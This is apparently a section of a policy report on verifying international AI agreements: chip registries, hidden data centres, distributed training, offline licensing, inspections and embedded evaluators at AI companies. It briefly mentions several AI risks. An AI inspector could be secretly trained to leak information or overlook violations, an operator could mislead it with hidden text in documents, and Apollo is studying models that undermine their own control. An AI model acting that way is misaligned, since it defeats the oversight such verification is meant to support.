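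Rewards can encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In a 2016 case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle. Rewards could also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently.

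Interviews can leak secrets too. The two sides could agree in advance on which questions the verifier may ask, and employees could tell their employer if an interviewer pressed them for anything else. Baker and colleagues also mention better lie detectors, but don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

### Fewer witnesses as AI does more of the research

AI systems now do part of the work these witnesses used to do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July 2026, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

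If each person working on a run has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, using AI agents to cut the staff from 85 to ten would lower the chance of a report from 57 percent to about 10 percent. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI replaces every engineer, some people will still be needed to lead the organisation, build and maintain the data centres, and perhaps oversee the finished systems. Electricians and security guards can testify that a building exists and is busy, but they usually can't tell whether its chips are training a model or serving a chatbot. Automation therefore weakens interviews more as a check on workloads than as a way of finding hidden sites.

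The AI systems themselves could provide evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that AI agents involved in AI research keep logs of what they do and observe, which a trusted verifier could consult. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train such agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An operator could remove this behaviour or never add it, but the people who did so would again be potential witnesses. Logs kept by an agent have the same problem as logs kept by a chip, because the operator controls the machine that stores them.

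### How soon inspectors could start and what they would see

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 how long various methods would take to prepare. The table lists some of those estimates alongside what each method would reveal to the verifier's staff.

| Method | Time to prepare | What the verifier's staff would see |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | The building and its hardware |
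| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year | Answers to agreed questions, and anything a whistleblower adds |
| A registry of training transcripts kept by the operator | Under 1 year | Nothing until somebody checks the transcripts |
| Inspectors reading code | 1–2 years | Training methods, the model's design and possibly data |
| An AI system that reads secret material for both sides | 1–4 years | Only its conclusion |
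| A trusted cluster | 1–6 years | A pass or a fail |

Of the methods in the table that examine the operator's code or transcripts, the quickest to set up also exposes the most. The report behind these estimates describes this as a trade-off in which greater access makes up for less mature technology, and it expresses hope that governments could agree on strong verification soon if they allowed enough access. But it warns that by the time a treaty is necessary, the code and weights of advanced models may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, comparable to the locations of its nuclear weapons.

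Inspectors who read code could remember an idea that would save a competitor months of experiments. Isolating them on site only delays any leak until their posting ends. The delay has some value because methods go out of date, but few states would want to rely on it.

An AI inspector could solve this problem, because the operator and the verifier could wipe its memory after each job. Unlike a fixed program, it could also follow up on something unexpected. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents have become much more capable since then, but two rival governments would still have to agree that neither had secretly trained the agent to leak information or overlook violations. The operator might also try to mislead the agent with text hidden in the documents it reads.

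Until such an agent or a trusted cluster is available, most governments would probably not let foreign inspectors read code routinely, because doing so would expose too many secrets. Inspectors could start with interviews and chip counts, and ask to read code only when a discrepancy gave them a specific reason.

### Evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

The nearest thing to this kind of inspection in practice began in October 2026, when Anthropic started giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR publishes the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use equipment and workspace that Anthropic provides. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require certain redactions. The company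 said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, and gave computing and training information, which a treaty verifier would also need, as examples of what is commercially sensitive.

The first reports show that outside evaluators can learn much more than the public may see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence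 is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which are to examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The agreements cover matters that a treaty would also have to settle, including a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, how disputes are resolved and the timing of publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A short item on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, reports that the assessors may consult internal models, source code and training data.

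Each organisation works within a limited scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, such as those for deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

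Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had also published its own list of what outside assessors should test and the principles they should follow, including giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication.

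Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and, as it acknowledges, close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't remove its supervisors. But METR later found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold, which shows that evaluators without legal powers can still publish an unwelcome conclusion.

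A treaty inspector would need rights that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has granted. Both companies chose their evaluators, agreed on the scope of the work and can decline to continue it. Under a treaty, another government or an international body would choose the inspectors, and an operator that turned them away would be in breach. Inspections would still depend on states honouring the treaty. Those under New START stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

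Unlike the embedded evaluators, a treaty inspector has to rule out a training run that the operator never mentioned, and has to assume that the operator prepared the building, the records and perhaps the staff for the visit. The evaluators study the behaviour and risks of a company's models and its research, which they can do well without knowing what every chip in the company's data centres computed. None of the published plans for embedded evaluation includes comparing the company's training records with its chip-hours.

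Redaction would have to work differently too. Anthropic's readers can accept that METR saw evidence they didn't, because they don't have to act on it. A government deciding whether to limit its own AI development would want to know how strong the evidence was, and wouldn't let the operator alone decide what to redact. It could still adopt METR's practice of stating which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, so that states relying on an inspection know which findings they are taking on trust.

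## Whether workload verification reduces the need to monitor facilities

Governments can monitor facilities in two ways. Facility detection means finding undeclared data centres from outside, for example with satellite images, records of power use or spies. Site monitoring means watching a known data centre from inside, with cameras, meters, seals and inspectors. Workload verification increases the need for site monitoring, because most of its evidence comes from equipment in the building. It does little to help find hidden data centres, and the better it works, the more reason a cheat has to build one. A reliable record of who holds the chips helps more with that search.

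A verifier can look for data centres without anyone's permission, but it needs the operator's consent to learn what they compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish unilateral techniques, such as satellites and intelligence work, from cooperative ones, in which a state helps to demonstrate its own compliance. They think unilateral techniques make it harder for a state to run undeclared sites but can't reliably show what a rival's data centres compute.

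### How small a data centre can be before outsiders miss it

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outside methods work as sites get smaller. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The table gives their findings for three site sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Data centres worldwide at least this large | Can satellites find it? |
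|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Usually, if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325 to 30,000 | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | No |

The boundary at 10 MW comes from a single open-source analysis of satellite images. Its classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also conclude that if a state tries to hide its sites, a verifier can't rule out even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

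The smallest site in the table is the hardest for a strict treaty to deal with. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container and draw about as much power as a mid-sized commercial building, of which there are millions. Those chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than a year. Nobody could find every such container from outside, so enforcing a limit that low requires knowing who has the chips.

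### The case for tracking chips instead of data centres

In an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argued for tracking chips from the factory through each resale and using the search for secret data centres mainly as a supplement. Their argument has three premises, and the figures behind each have changed since.

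A large run could use many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that divides 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they thought a state that had the chips could probably hide a site that size.

Newer chips strengthen this premise. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026), leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. The overview also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies an annual gain closer to 30 percent. At either rate, chips two years newer could do the work of 5,000 H100s on between 3 and 4 MW, well below the level at which satellite monitoring becomes dependable.

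An operator would also need fewer sites than the example assumes to exceed a low limit. One of the 20 sites could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about six days. The operator would need all 20 only for a run like the 3 × 10^26 FLOP one described earlier, which would take 90 days if splitting the work across sites didn't slow it down.

Most data centres hold no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart supported this with a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80 percent of data-centre power went to work other than AI. A rule that made states declare every data centre above, say, 5 MW would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, some of which run classified government networks. Inspectors would check these buildings only to find out whether they held AI chips.

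That percentage has probably fallen. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But AI companies put their chips in very large sites, so the proportion of data centres without any is probably still higher than the share of power suggests. The premise holds for medium-sized sites, where the search is hardest. It is weakest for the giant new sites, which a verifier would want to visit anyway.

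Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories in the chip supply chain that a verifier would need to watch. The chain is still narrow two years later. Besides TSMC, it depends on three companies for most of the high-bandwidth memory and on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits.

AI chips are easier to count at some points in the supply chain than at others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor wafers. An inspector at a wafer factory would therefore have to pick out AI chips from a much larger number of other products, while nearly everything on the packaging line would be relevant.

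A count at TSMC would miss Huawei's chips, about 6 percent of the total in 2025, because they come from a separate Chinese supply chain. Volumes are also so large that losing track of a small fraction would matter. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. If 1 percent of those chips went missing, whoever had them would have twice the computing power of the example cluster.

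### Chips that are already missing

Monitoring factories does not address chips that have already left them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore calls for dedicated tracking of the black market, partly to make sure that state projects don't obtain chips that way.

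Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips have no known owner. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each of those performed like an H100, a single operator with all of them could complete a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in nine days. Nobody has suggested that such a cluster exists, but a million chips is a rough upper bound on how large one could be.

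Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch AI had matched just 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, although it was looking only for large ones.

Scher and Thiergart concluded that an international agreement should monitor both chips and data centres, with chips as the more reliable target. For domestic rules, they thought monitoring data centres alone might be enough, because companies have less reason and less ability to hide a site. The newer evidence supports that ranking for chips made from now on. For existing chips, a verifier still has to search for buildings, because in many cases no record shows where the chips are.

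### What has changed in distributed training

The example of 20 sites depends on distributed training, which spreads one training run over chips in different places. It takes two main forms. A large company can link its own data centres with fast private cables, or many participants can pool their chips over the ordinary internet.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that companies have already trained several frontier models across multiple data centres. In 2024, the evidence for training over slower links came mostly from small experiments, but two results from 2026 go further.

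*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that divides chips into "islands", which continue training without waiting for one another. The team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1 percent with the new method and 64.4 percent with ordinary training. A run can continue after losing a whole island, so shutting down one site would not necessarily stop it. A run can also mix older and newer chips, so old chips that were never registered would remain useful.

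*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. It performed about as well as models of similar scale trained in single data centres. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the draft treaty's limit.

Open projects that train models over the internet are a minor concern for now under a rule about the frontier, but an immediate one under a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) found that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier runs. Their computation was growing about twentyfold a year, which means doubling about every three months, while that of frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. Epoch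 AI still thought internet runs unlikely to catch up this decade, because it doubted that their organisers could gather enough chips. Slow connections seemed a smaller obstacle.

A state that already has the chips doesn't need to recruit volunteers. It would mainly lose efficiency. Scher and Thiergart supposed, for illustration, that splitting a run among 20 sites might carry a 30 percent penalty. The research Epoch AI reviewed suggests a larger one, with eight groups of chips needing about 1.5 times the computation of one. If the trend continued, 20 groups would need about 1.8 times as much as one, and the 90-day run would take more than five months. A government determined to break a treaty would probably accept that delay.

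*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes from simulations that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit using only sites too small to require registration. For the largest runs, this result extrapolates far beyond published experiments. Training this way is also slow and inefficient, so an evader would need more chips in total and more people to install and maintain them, which would make it easier to detect. The paper therefore recommends chip registries and whistleblower programmes. It rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private evaders and moderately effective against states.

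Ansari describes the strongest sceptical position in this debate, that outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically if distributed training keeps improving. That would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on finding large buildings, but a smaller one for a verifier with a complete chip register, since a distributed run still needs chips.

### How verified workloads could narrow the search

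The argument that workload verification reduces the need for facility detection starts from an ideal case in which every chip is on a register and the verifier has checked what each one computed. If satellite images then show a large data centre, the verifier can look up the building and the work done there, and should visit immediately if it is not listed. The verifier would only need to search for unregistered chips.

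Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the verifier also tracks all new chips from the factory, it needs to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins, because nothing can be added to the hidden stock afterwards. The hidden chips would also gradually become obsolete. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop using a leading chip for frontier training about 3.9 years after its release. But a treaty that slowed the whole industry would also slow this obsolescence, because old chips fall behind only when better ones replace them.

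Most of this saving comes from the register. A verifier with a complete register but no idea what the chips computed would have just as few hidden chips to look for. Workload verification contributes less, by keeping registered chips from helping hidden ones. An operator with a modest hidden site might want to borrow capacity from its declared cluster, and a device that records the cluster's traffic could expose this. Interviews about workloads can also uncover undeclared facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that setting up a data centre involves researchers, hardware vendors and cooling technicians, any of whom might reveal an undeclared one.

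One objection to designs that record a cluster's traffic is that they presuppose trusted chip tracking. If a government and its companies can together build a data centre without the verifier's knowledge, even a perfect record of the known ones proves little. A designer can reply that hidden sites are a very important problem, but one that comes before workload verification and has solutions that are more political than technical. This is a sensible way to divide the engineering, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty still has to take hidden sites into account.

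### Chips that stop without a licence

A verifier wouldn't need to find a hidden data centre if the chips inside it didn't work. Under a proposal called offline licensing, each chip stops working when its licence expires, so the owner must regularly renew it with the authority that runs the scheme. The authority could refuse to renew licences for chips that had left their declared site or whose owner had failed a workload check.

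The length of the licence determines how much computation a diverted chip can perform before it stops. Suppose an operator moves the 10,000 chips of the example cluster to a secret site on the day it renews their licences. With 30-day licences, the chips could perform 10^25 FLOP. To keep the total below 10^24, the licences would have to last less than three days, or less than seven hours for 100,000 chips. With licences that short, a fault at the licensing authority could halt a country's lawful AI services the same day.

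*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also describes a companion mechanism that allows fast communication only within approved groups of chips, which would interfere directly with training runs that span several sites. A simpler measure is to monitor whether chips stop responding to location checks. If thousands stop at once, the authorities have a reason to investigate even though they don't know where the chips went.

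Current chips have neither the licensing nor the grouping mechanism, and according to the paper, manufacturers can add them later only if the chip already has suitable firmware. So the scheme wouldn't cover the chips that are hardest to find today, for as long as they remained useful. A state with its own laboratories might also defeat the lock on newer chips.

The political obstacle may be even larger. Whoever issues the licences can switch off the chips, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other that power. The Chip Security Act's supporters have already had to promise American companies and their customers that it won't require a kill switch.

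### What workload checks require inside the building

A network tap is useful only if no cable bypasses it, a power meter only if the chips draw no power from another supply, and a seal only if somebody checks whether it is intact. Devices like these therefore need guards, cameras or regular inspections. Harack and colleagues propose two designs for verifying computation, one using security features on the chip and one using recorders on the network. For both, they assume that the parties jointly inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

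Koopmanschap and Barten describe a possible arrangement for the start of a treaty, in which inspectors have ongoing physical access to the chips, cameras, power sensors and network equipment monitor the workload, and the verifier re-runs some of the declared jobs. Better automated checks could later reduce the inspectors' role, especially licensing, in which the chip itself would enforce part of the agreement. But the parties would then have to trust the chip and its maker instead of the inspectors.

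The cost of site monitoring depends heavily on the number of sites. If the world's 20.2 million frontier chips were all in data centres of 100,000 chips each, a verifier would have to equip and watch 202 buildings. If each data centre held 5,000 chips, there would be about 4,000 buildings. The draft treaty requires registration and monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. In the extreme case, if every cluster were that small, there would be more than 1.2 million.

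For this reason, Scher and Thiergart want governments to start concentrating chips in fewer places before a treaty exists. They suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres. Governments could also offer them cheap access to shared computing so that they don't need to own chips. Concentration would also help with detecting facilities, because a small group of AI chips outside the approved sites would no longer have an innocent explanation.

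Successful workload verification would push some cheating out of the buildings that inspectors can enter and into ones they don't know about. If an operator can no longer misuse its registered chips, unregistered ones become more valuable to it. Smugglers could then charge more, and a state would have more reason to divert chips before they were registered.

### The weakest task sets the chance of detection

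Baker and colleagues express this idea as a rule about the verification tasks introduced at the beginning. A cheat needs only one way to break the agreement and will choose the one with the lowest risk. The chance of catching it is therefore roughly the lowest chance among the tasks:

P(regime) = min(P(false records), P(undeclared use), P(hidden site))

The example assumes that the verifier always succeeds at the remaining task, checking that honestly declared work obeys the rule, so the formula leaves it out. The percentages in the table are invented.

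| State of the regime | False records | Undeclared use | Hidden site | Chance of catching the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks on registered chips | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Strong checks on registered chips | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Almost perfect checks on registered chips | 99% | 99% | 60% | 60% |
| Strong checks and a better search for hidden sites | 80% | 80% | 75% | 75% |

When checks on registered chips are weak, the verifier's ability to find hidden sites adds little, because a cheater can falsify its records or secretly misuse its registered chips and escape detection nine times out of ten. Buying more satellite images wouldn't change that. Raising the detection rate for registered chips to 80 percent increases the overall chance of catching the cheater from 10 to 60 percent, since the cheater would then switch to a hidden site. Further spending on workload verification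 achieves nothing until hidden sites become easier to find.

A government might hope to pay for workload verification by cutting back on facility detection. If it did so after reaching the second row of the example, each percentage point it lost in the chance of finding hidden sites would lower the chance of catching a violation by one percentage point.

The rule assumes that the cheat knows the odds and can use any route equally easily. In practice, building a secret data centre costs more than misusing an existing one, and an operator that can't get unregistered chips can't build a secret one at all. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that high costs could lead a cheat to accept a riskier route. A good chip register would have this effect, which is another reason to count it as helping to detect facilities.

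Small violations spread over several routes are also an exception. Suppose an operator does a third of a forbidden run under false records, a third as undeclared work and a third at a hidden site. Because each part is small, the verifier has only a 20 percent chance of noticing it. If those chances are independent, the probability that the verifier notices at least one part is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49 percent. That is lower than the 60 percent risk of doing the whole run at a hidden site, so the operator benefits from splitting it. But if the verifier had a 30 percent chance of noticing each part, the combined risk would be 66 percent, and splitting the run would make detection more likely.

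Baker and colleagues recommend setting each threshold at half the overall limit, which protects against a cheat that combines two routes. A cheat that combines three routes, each just under half the limit, could still reach nearly one and a half times the limit. To cover all three, a verifier would have to set each threshold at a third of the limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten predict that finding hidden capacity will be the weakest task as limits fall. They reason that a verifier watches each registered chip individually, so a lower limit means more work but doesn't make verification fail. This is too favourable to workload verification. As the figures for compute accounting showed, a verifier that leaves a tenth of a large site's chip-hours unexplained can enforce a high limit but not a low one. Their confidence depends partly on being able to shut the facility down completely as a last resort.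 If the treaty is supposed to let lawful work continue, undeclared use of registered chips, like hidden capacity, becomes harder to detect as the limit falls.

They also don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on hidden sites, because progress there may be harder and a verifier can't neglect any of the tasks.

### Which agreements existing hardware can verify

Harack and colleagues assessed several kinds of agreement as things stood in 2025 and as they might stand after five years of serious effort. The table gives five of their examples.

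| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips with another state | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool computing for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

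States can already verify a joint project because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources. Under an agreement to supply chips, the supplier can verify only the delivery and has to accept some risk that the recipient will later misuse the chips.

Only an agreement on what data centres compute needs workload verification. By this assessment, states would currently be near the first row of the invented table, where weak checks on registered chips limit the whole regime. Improving workload verification is therefore the right priority for now, though it would eventually leave hidden sites as the main weakness.

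Workload verification would require new equipment in existing data centres and a neutral data centre to serve as the trusted cluster. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install the equipment outside the chips within months if governments made a focused effort, whereas new features on the chips would take years. Progress in distributed training would not change their forecast much, because they already assumed that splitting a run among many sites would carry little penalty. That assumption means small data centres need monitoring as well as large ones.

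Another proposed research topic is an arrangement for armed forces, which may refuse to reveal where their chips are. A military could keep its chips in containers fitted with monitoring equipment and move them to undisclosed places. The verifier would know what those chips computed without knowing where they were. The verifier would still need a way to confirm that the military had no other containers.
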